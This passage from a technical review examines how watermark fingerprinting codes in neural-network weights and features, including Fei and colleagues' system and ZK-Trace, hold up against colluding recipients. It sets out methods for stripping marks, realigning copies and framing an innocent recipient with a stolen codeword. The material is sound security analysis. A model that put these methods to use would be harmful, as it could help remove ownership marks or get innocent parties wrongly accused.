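Fei and colleagues also tried three nonlinear ways of merging two copies: taking each weight at random from one of the copies, keeping whichever weight had the larger absolute value, and using a power mean (the square root of the average of the squared weights). The results were even worse, at 5.2 to 6.2 decibels.

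In all these tests on pairs, the marks still matched each colluder about 75 per cent of the time. This is surprising because the module was badly damaged, and resetting it to random values cut the match to 50 per cent, the level of chance. Fei and colleagues call the effect of averaging on the marks mathematically inevitable, but do not explain why so much of the codeword survives.

They present their system as the first of its kind to resist collusion in this way. Lei, Gai and colleagues had earlier reported in *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) that averaging two recipients' copies of their system seriously damaged the images, but they gave no numbers.

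### Can colluders undo the transformation?

Colluders could try to put their copies' units back in matching order before averaging. Fei and colleagues conclude that colluders cannot search through all the possibilities, because 128! orders and 2<sup>256</sup> patterns of sign flips give more than 10<sup>292</sup> combinations, not counting rescaling. They report no test in which colluders tried to realign their copies.

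The number of possible arrangements matters only if colluders have to guess the right one. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, matched the units of separately trained networks, including one with about 10<sup>35,160</sup> possible arrangements. Their fastest method generally took between seconds and a few minutes. It compares the weights of each unit in one network with those of each unit in the other and looks for the best overall pairing. Finding that pairing is difficult across many layers at once, but for a single layer, as in the module here, it is an *assignment problem*, which standard algorithms solve efficiently (*Model Merging*, 2026).

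These copies should be especially easy to match, because they all had the same mixing weights before the transformation. Each unit has a list of 128 incoming weights. Reordering moves the list, while rescaling and sign flips multiply it by one number. Colluders can therefore compare the lists in two copies to find pairs that are exact multiples of each other, which takes at most 128 × 128 = 16,384 comparisons. Dividing one list by the other gives the relative scale and sign.

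Colluders may not need to match the units. The module's equation has no nonlinear step, so they can multiply it out into one matrix, W<sub>2</sub>diag(γ)W<sub>1</sub>, and one list of constants, W<sub>2</sub>β. Neither depends on the order, scale or signs that the distributor chose. Averaging the multiplied-out versions gives a merged copy that behaves as if the distributor had never applied the transformation. In the two-unit example, both copies multiply out to 2x, so their average is also 2x. Fei and colleagues do not discuss this shortcut, but it follows from their equations.

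Tests of similar defences, which aim to stop people from merging models trained for different tasks, also suggest that realignment is a serious threat. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, tested one that reorders and rescales units. In one set of image classifiers, it cut the merged models' average accuracy from 78.1 to 5.9 per cent, but realignment restored it to 77.8 per cent. Their own defence, MergeLock, mixes the weights with random invertible matrices, and accuracy stayed at 5.4 per cent after they tried to realign the models using rotations.

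Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) soon defeated MergeLock in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*. They compared each protected model with the public model it was trained from and solved for a matrix that would undo the protection. In their tests, this raised accuracy from 5.1 to 66.4 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for unprotected models. They did not test the system of Fei and colleagues. Its module has no public original, but colluders could use one another's copies as the reference.

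Building the protection into training may work better against ordinary merging. Guo and colleagues trained models to move further from the public original before scrambling them, which limited recovery to 27.4 per cent. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to fail when someone rescales the changes made by fine-tuning, as merging often does. Neither method is easy to apply to recipients' copies of a single model. Those copies share most of their fine-tuning changes, so they stay close to one another, and averaging them does not shrink the shared changes.

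### When marks in the weights can move

Recipients can use function-preserving changes too. This undermines codes that store marks in weights, because recipients can change even shared marks without harming the model. Suppose the distributor in the two-unit example reads a positive weight into unit 1 as a 1 and a negative weight as a 0. A recipient with only one copy can turn the 3 into −3 and change the sign of the outgoing weight to compensate, which rewrites the mark without affecting the output.

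If every mark were the sign of a weight in a separate unit like this, a single recipient could write any codeword. That recipient's feasible set would contain every possible word, so no code with two or more recipients could be frameproof. A recipient who knew a victim's codeword could copy it exactly, and even one who didn't could scramble the marks to avoid being traced.

Which changes preserve the output depends on the network. In networks like those in the DeepMarks tests, flipping signs would change the output, but recipients can reorder units or rescale them by positive factors. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) lists output-preserving changes for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and uses those changes to carry marks.

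Reordering alone can defeat a distributor who looks for marks in fixed places, as most methods of reading weights do, according to *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026). In *MeMark* (2026), reordering left a network's output almost exactly the same, but the distributor's key no longer pointed to the marked units. The distributor could find them again by pairing units that responded similarly. Even after further training and heavy pruning, at most 3.1 per cent of the recovered marks were wrong. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) had proposed a similar method of recovering marks.

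Another solution is to put the marks in quantities that these changes do not affect. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the product of two weight matrices, which stays the same when a recipient transforms one matrix and compensates in the other. For a code to work in network weights, each position must refer to such a quantity or to a unit the distributor can find by its behaviour. Marks read from a model's output, such as the 48 marks in the images of Fei and colleagues, avoid the problem because a change that preserves every output also preserves the marks.

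### Are 48 marks too few for a tracing code?

Fei and colleagues don't use tracing codes, mainly because they want to stop colluders from making a working copy, and tracing begins only after one exists. They add that tracing requires a separate algorithm and that existing systems may not have room for enough marks to provide the redundancy that tracing codes need.

The objection about capacity holds for codes that let colluders set each disputed mark freely. A Tardos code needs about 230 bits, by the bell-curve estimate given earlier, to protect 100 recipients against pairs of colluders with a total false-accusation chance of 1 in 1,000. Fei and colleagues calculate that 48 bits could serve up to about 20 million recipients whose codewords differ in at least 12 positions. But that spacing, which protects against reading errors, does not protect against colluders who combine codewords.

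Plain averaging gives colluders less freedom, so 48 marks may be enough to catch pairs. If the marks on which two colluders differ vary from one image to the next, a distributor with many images could identify the roughly 24 marks that stay the same. Both colluders match all of these, while an outsider has about a 1 in 17 million chance of doing so. Even among 10,000 recipients, the colluders would almost certainly be the only two who fit. Neither Fei and colleagues nor Fernandez and colleagues tested this method. It would not work for five colluders, who share only about three of the 48 marks.

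Prevention can be combined with tracing because the transformation leaves the marks in the images unchanged. Fernandez and colleagues suggested using stronger tracing codes in 2023, and Fei and colleagues list tests with binary fingerprint codes as future work. Without such a code, only the ordinary matching rule would be available to trace colluders who managed to realign their copies, and it would miss most pairs.

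## ZK-Trace: a direct test of framing by combined model copies

Unlike Fei and colleagues, Karim and colleagues counted wrongful accusations in their tests of ZK-Trace, published in September 2026. They found none when they merged copies carrying a Tardos code. They also tried to frame stations, but not by the method a determined framer would probably choose.

### A public mark and a secret codeword

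The recipients are monitoring stations that train a classifier together by federated learning. Each station trains its own public 128-bit identity mark into its updates. The marks sit in the network's scaling parameters, and each station has its own lists of multipliers. The shared model carries all the stations' marks. With ten stations, about 95 per cent of each station's bits were still correct in the shared model, which was enough to recognise 98 per cent of the contributors on satellite data and all of them on CIFAR-10.

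Public marks show who helped train the model but not who leaked it, because every copy contains all of them. They are also easy to forge, since anyone who knows a station's bits can train them into another network.

ZK-Trace guards against impersonation with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a procedure in which a station proves that it holds a secret without revealing it. Someone without the secret can pass one round with a probability of about 2/3, so the proof has 331 rounds and takes about 37 seconds. Passing establishes only a station's identity. Karim and colleagues note that a leaker can pass as easily as an innocent recipient.

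To trace leaks, the server adds a secret codeword to each copy before sending it out. It trains the copy a little more on data of its own, minimising

L<sub>task</sub> + (λ/n) × Σ<sub>b</sub> max(0, μ − s<sub>b</sub>r<sub>b</sub>).

Here L<sub>task</sub> is the usual classification error, n is the number of secret marks, and λ sets how much the marks count. The intended value of mark b is s<sub>b</sub>, either +1 or −1, and r<sub>b</sub> is its current reading. The penalty for a mark disappears once its reading has the right sign and is at least μ from zero. All copies use the same n positions, and the intended values come from a Tardos code.

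### Reading the codeword from weights or from features

The weight version stores 512 secret marks in the scaling parameters, a length that Karim and colleagues chose for coalitions of two.

The feature version uses the 512 numbers, called *features*, that the network computes from an input just before classifying it. The server feeds its 2,048 fixed inputs to the suspect network and takes a weighted sum of the features for each one. The sign of each sum gives one bit of the codeword. This longer codeword is meant for coalitions of three. The server needs access to the features, which an online service that returns only category names would not provide.

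Karim and colleagues treat the lists of multipliers as public, which helps an outside judge repeat the reading. It also lets a station read the codeword in its own copy and try to change particular marks. Spreading each mark over thousands of parameters makes this difficult only for someone who does not know the multipliers.

### A certificate for each recovered word

A threshold that is safe for every word a coalition might produce must be high. For ten stations, 512 marks and a false-accusation limit of 1 in 1,000, the general bound in ZK-Trace gives a threshold of about 200. Even without reading errors, a member of a colluding pair would average only about 170, so most pairs would escape.

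ZK-Trace instead uses a threshold of about 101 and then checks whether that is high enough for the particular word recovered from the leaked copy. The server knows the word and the secret biases, so it can work out how an innocent station's score is distributed. Suppose the recovered mark at some position is 1 and the bias there is p. An innocent station holds a 1 with probability p, and the average of e<sup>α × score</sup> at that position is

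M<sub>b</sub> = p e<sup>α√((1−p)/p)</sup> + (1−p) e<sup>−α√(p/(1−p))</sup>.

If the recovered mark is 0, the two exponents change sign. Multiplying these averages over all the positions gives a limit on the chance that any of N stations is innocent and still scores above the threshold z:

N × e<sup>−αz</sup> × M<sub>1</sub> × M<sub>2</sub> × … × M<sub>n</sub>.

This holds for every positive α, so a computer searches for the value that gives the lowest limit. The resulting calculation is the *certificate*. It uses arithmetic that tracks rounding errors, so rounding cannot make a failed certificate look valid.

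The limit on an innocent station's chance of a high score can depend heavily on the recovered word. If all 512 biases were 0.1 and the leaked copy showed only 1s, an innocent station would gain 3 points at each position where it held a 1 and lose a third of a point elsewhere. Enough large gains could push its score over 101 by chance, and the calculated limit on that probability is about 1 in 520. If the copy showed only 0s, the gains would be small and the losses large, and the limit would be about 1 in 26,000. ZK-Trace divides its allowance of 1 in 1,000 equally between very high and very low scores, so a certificate for a high score requires a limit of 1 in 2,000 or lower. Of these two words, only the all-0 word would meet that requirement.

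When a certificate passes, the server names the station with the highest score. A high score without a valid certificate counts only as a lead. The server also checks for very low scores, because a station that has deliberately reversed its own marks will match its codeword much less often than expected by chance.

The limit applies to each investigation separately, so a distributor who allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false accusation each time could make about one in 1,000 investigations. The certificate also relies on the independence condition behind all Tardos codes, that the leaked word does not depend on an innocent station's codeword. The calculation cannot show when this condition has failed.

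### What happened when copies were merged

Karim and colleagues simulated ten stations and used a ResNet-18 network. They divided about 100,000 satellite-signal recordings, covering six kinds of interference, among the stations, then repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs. All the satellite recordings came from one measurement campaign, so the simulated stations differed less from one another than real receivers at separate sites would.

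The ZK-Trace test with certificates used weight marks and sixteen separate training runs. For each run, it covered all ten single copies and the averages of all 45 possible pairs.

| Data | Training runs | Single copies traced | Pairs traced | Cases with an innocent station named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite interference | 6 | 60 of 60 | 270 of 270 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100 of 100 | 442 of 450 | 0 |

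All 880 certificates for high scores passed. In the eight missed cases, the server named nobody.

The count of zero is weaker evidence than the certificates. If the true rate of false accusations were 2 in 1,000, twice the permitted rate, there would still be about a one in four chance of no false accusations in 720 independent trials. The pairs were also not fully independent, because those from the same run used the same ten copies.

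In a separate test with larger coalitions, the server accused anyone above a fixed threshold, without certificates. The table shows how often it accused at least one colluder and nobody innocent. The results for the weight marks use a threshold of 97.

| Marks | Data | 2 colluders | 3 colluders | 5 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Satellite | 100% | 65% | 10% |
| Weights | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
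| Features | Satellite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold raised the share of three-member coalitions that the server caught using weight marks to 95 per cent on satellite data and 75 per cent on CIFAR-10. With eight colluders, the server still caught only 15 per cent of coalitions on satellite data and none on CIFAR-10 using weight marks, compared with 76 and 100 per cent using feature marks. It accused no innocent station at any coalition size, although a coalition of eight leaves only two innocent stations to accuse. Each weight-mark percentage is based on only 20 coalitions, and each feature-mark percentage on 50.

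The weight marks lowered the copies' accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and the feature marks lowered it by 4.8 points on satellite data and 6.1 on CIFAR-10. These figures come from short tests in which the network chooses among five categories. When Karim and colleagues tested six kinds of interference separately, the share of cases that marked copies recognised fell by 10.9 points on average and by 18 points for the worst-affected kind. The shared model, which carries no secret marks, lost no accuracy.

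One further result seems to conflict with the absence of false accusations. To imitate differences between receivers, Karim and colleagues changed the strength and noise level of the satellite signals. They report that tracing still succeeded in all 100 trials, but that *isolation*, which they define as naming the leaker and accusing nobody innocent, fell towards the level of chance. If the server still named the leaker, this suggests that it also accused innocent stations. Karim and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and it may come from the way they scored this test. The result matters because real stations will have different receivers.

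### Errors where the colluders' codewords agreed

In the averaged pairs, the weight marks showed the wrong value at some positions where both colluders' codewords agreed, which breaks the marking assumption. This happened at 11.2 per cent of those positions on satellite data and 14.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. Two stations should agree in roughly 380 of the 512 positions, so 40 to 50 shared marks were wrong in a typical pair.

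The errors at shared marks probably come from the single copies rather than from averaging. If both copies have the right sign for a weighted sum, their average does too, so any error at a shared mark must already have been in at least one colluder's copy. In the single copies, 12 per cent of marks were wrong on satellite data and 15 per cent on CIFAR-10, slightly more than in the merged pairs. The extra training had evidently failed to set every mark. Some failures may recur across copies, because all copies start from the same model and a mark that is hard to set in one may be hard to set in another.

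A distributor can check for this before sending a copy out, which would not be possible if merging caused the errors. More training might correct the marks but would reduce accuracy further. The feature marks had fewer errors in unaltered copies, under 9 per cent on satellite data and under 0.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. But averaging the copies' weights does not average their features, so merging can change a feature mark that was correct in both copies.

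The certificate holds for any recovered word, so the errors do not weaken it, but they do affect the guarantee that colluders will be caught. For pairs, Karim and colleagues prove that the server will miss both members less than 1 per cent of the time if it uses 512 marks and a threshold of 111, and no more than 4 per cent of the marks flip at random. The weight marks had about three times as many errors as this allows, so the good results with pairs are experimental and do not follow from the proof. A code that relies on correct readings cannot tolerate such errors, as the DeepMarks-style system's false accusations showed.

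### What one station can do to its own marks

A leaker may prefer to damage the marks without partners. Karim and colleagues tried several ways to do this. The table shows the share of weight marks that remained correct and the network's remaining accuracy for some of these methods.

| Change | Satellite: marks correct | Satellite: accuracy | CIFAR-10: marks correct | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
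| None | 96% | 93.4% | 94% | 84.9% |
| Further training | 96% | 82.2% | 94% | 79.1% |
| Removing half the channels | 95% | 31.2% | 94% | 52.0% |
| Heavy random noise | 78% | 26.7% | 76% | 26.0% |
| Resetting the scaling parameters in two later stages | 59% | 41.9% | 56% | 26.3% |
| Distillation | 50% | 80.4% | 51% | 80.6% |

The starting values match those of the public marks in the shared model, so the table seems to describe the public layer. The secret weight marks use the same parameters and the same kind of reading, so they would probably respond similarly, though they start with more errors.

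Further training, pruning and noise left enough marks to identify the stations as reliably as before. Pruning and noise also ruined the classifier, judged against the 20 per cent accuracy that guessing among five categories would give. *Distillation*, in which the leaker trains a new network to imitate the marked one, was far more effective at removing the marks. It does not make the new network copy the old scaling parameters, so the weight marks could be read no more accurately than chance, while most of the classifier's accuracy survived.

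Feature marks can survive distillation if the new network learns to reproduce the old one's features. They did so in all 20 runs with a network of the same design and in 19 of 20 with a larger one, ResNet-34. They disappeared in all 20 runs when the new network learned only from the old one's outputs. A leaker can also remove them without retraining, by applying a random rotation to the features. The network's outputs stay the same, but the server can no longer use its weighted sums to read the marks. The marks failed in all 20 tests of this attack. A server that still has the original might be able to estimate the rotation and undo it, much as distributors can match reordered units, but Karim and colleagues did not try this.

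They also tested a leaker who reverses the weight marks and replaces the feature marks with random ones. This leaker escaped in 5 of 20 runs when it used as much training as the server had used to write the marks, and in all 20 when it used twice as much. When it used four times as much, the weight scores fell so low that the server detected tampering every time. The leaker cannot see the score, so it must guess when to stop. No innocent station came under suspicion in any of these tests, but the tests show that a station can change its own codeword substantially.

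### What the framing tests tried

In one test, the framer copied every bit of a victim's public identity mark correctly into a model. The server then read the secret codeword and did not accuse the victim in any of the ten trials. The framer also failed to pass as the victim in the zero-knowledge proof, and a check against the registry exposed every attempt to substitute false evidence.

This shows why the system needs two layers. A distributor who relied on the public marks would have blamed the victim every time. But copying the public bits is a weak test of the secret codeword. The two sets of bits are unrelated, so the framer is no more likely to match the victim's codeword this way than by making any other change.

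The other test involved 400 "steered" coalitions, and again the server accused no innocent station. A program moved the word that the server had recovered towards the majority value among the colluders, without altering a model or targeting a victim. This edit made the colluders easier to catch, because the majority value is their own. In the strongest version, the share of marks that differed from a colluder's codeword fell from 28 to 11 per cent. A framer would instead want to move the word away from the colluders and towards one particular outsider.

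Such an attack worked well in a test on audio recordings. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five systems that hide a 10- or 16-bit number in each recipient's copy of a recording. The colluders knew their own numbers and those of possible victims, and chose each copy's weight in the mix. Suppose a victim has a 1 at a position where only two of five colluders do. An equal mix would tend to give a 0, but the colluders can obtain a 1 by giving those two copies more than half the total weight.

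With eight copies, the colluders produced the chosen victim's exact number in 92.3 per cent of attempts against TimbreWM. They succeeded in 44 and 54 per cent of attempts against two other systems, and in about 1 per cent against the remaining two, whose decoders respond less predictably to mixing. With one of those decoders, mixing two copies often changed bits that both copies shared.

The audio result does not carry over directly to ZK-Trace. Liu and colleagues treated every possible number as assigned to someone, used no code designed against collusion, and let each group of colluders target the ten victims it could reach most easily. With TimbreWM, the colluders also had to match only ten bits. Eight colluders who can adjust only the proportions of a mix are unlikely to reproduce a chosen 512-bit word.

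But stations in ZK-Trace hold the weights and know the multipliers, so they can do more than mix copies. A station that obtains a stolen copy of another's model can read about 85 to 88 per cent of the victim's secret weight marks correctly. It can then repeat the server's training step on its own copy, using the victim's marks as the target. Overwriting its own marks would take extra training, but the tests with reversed marks suggest that this is feasible. If it succeeds, the server will recover much the same word as if the victim had leaked the model. The certificate should also pass, because it depends only on the recovered word and the biases. Karim and colleagues did not test this attack.

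### Secrecy and an honest distributor

ZK-Trace's protection for innocent stations therefore depends on keeping their codewords from potential framers. Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues, in *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes*, list this secrecy as a separate assumption alongside the marking assumption. The codewords must stay secret for as long as a copy with those marks could be leaked.

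Stations also have to trust the distributor, who could leak a station's actual copy or falsify the scoring. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) describes how to falsify the scoring without forging a copy. The distributor waits for a real leak, picks some positions at random and replaces their secret biases with new ones from the same public distribution.

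The trick works because an innocent recipient's codeword typically agrees with the leaked word in about three-quarters of positions. With the true biases, most of these matches add few points. A new bias is unrelated to the marks at its position, so it may make a common match look like a rare one. With settings for three colluders, a match at a changed position adds 2.16 points on average and a mismatch subtracts the same amount. Each changed position therefore adds about 1.08 points to the innocent recipient's score. Changing about a fifth of the biases is enough to raise that score to the level of a real colluder's, and the false biases look as random as the true ones.

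A distributor can rule this out by committing to the biases before issuing any copies. In ZK-Trace, each station's commitment covers its codeword but not the biases, so the separately registered settings for reading and scoring have to specify them. Karim and colleagues add that proving which copy a station received would require a signed receipt.

Charpentier and colleagues also proposed a way to keep the full codeword from the distributor. For each position, the distributor encrypts a list of bits in which the proportion of 1s equals the secret bias. The recipient picks one without seeing the list, and the distributor does not learn which. The resulting codeword has the right statistical pattern, but the distributor knows only part of it, enough to draw up a list of suspects for a judge. The encrypted lists stay in a public directory that nobody can alter, so nobody can change the biases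 later. ZK-Trace could not use this protocol as it stands, because its server trains the marks into each copy and must know every bit to do so.
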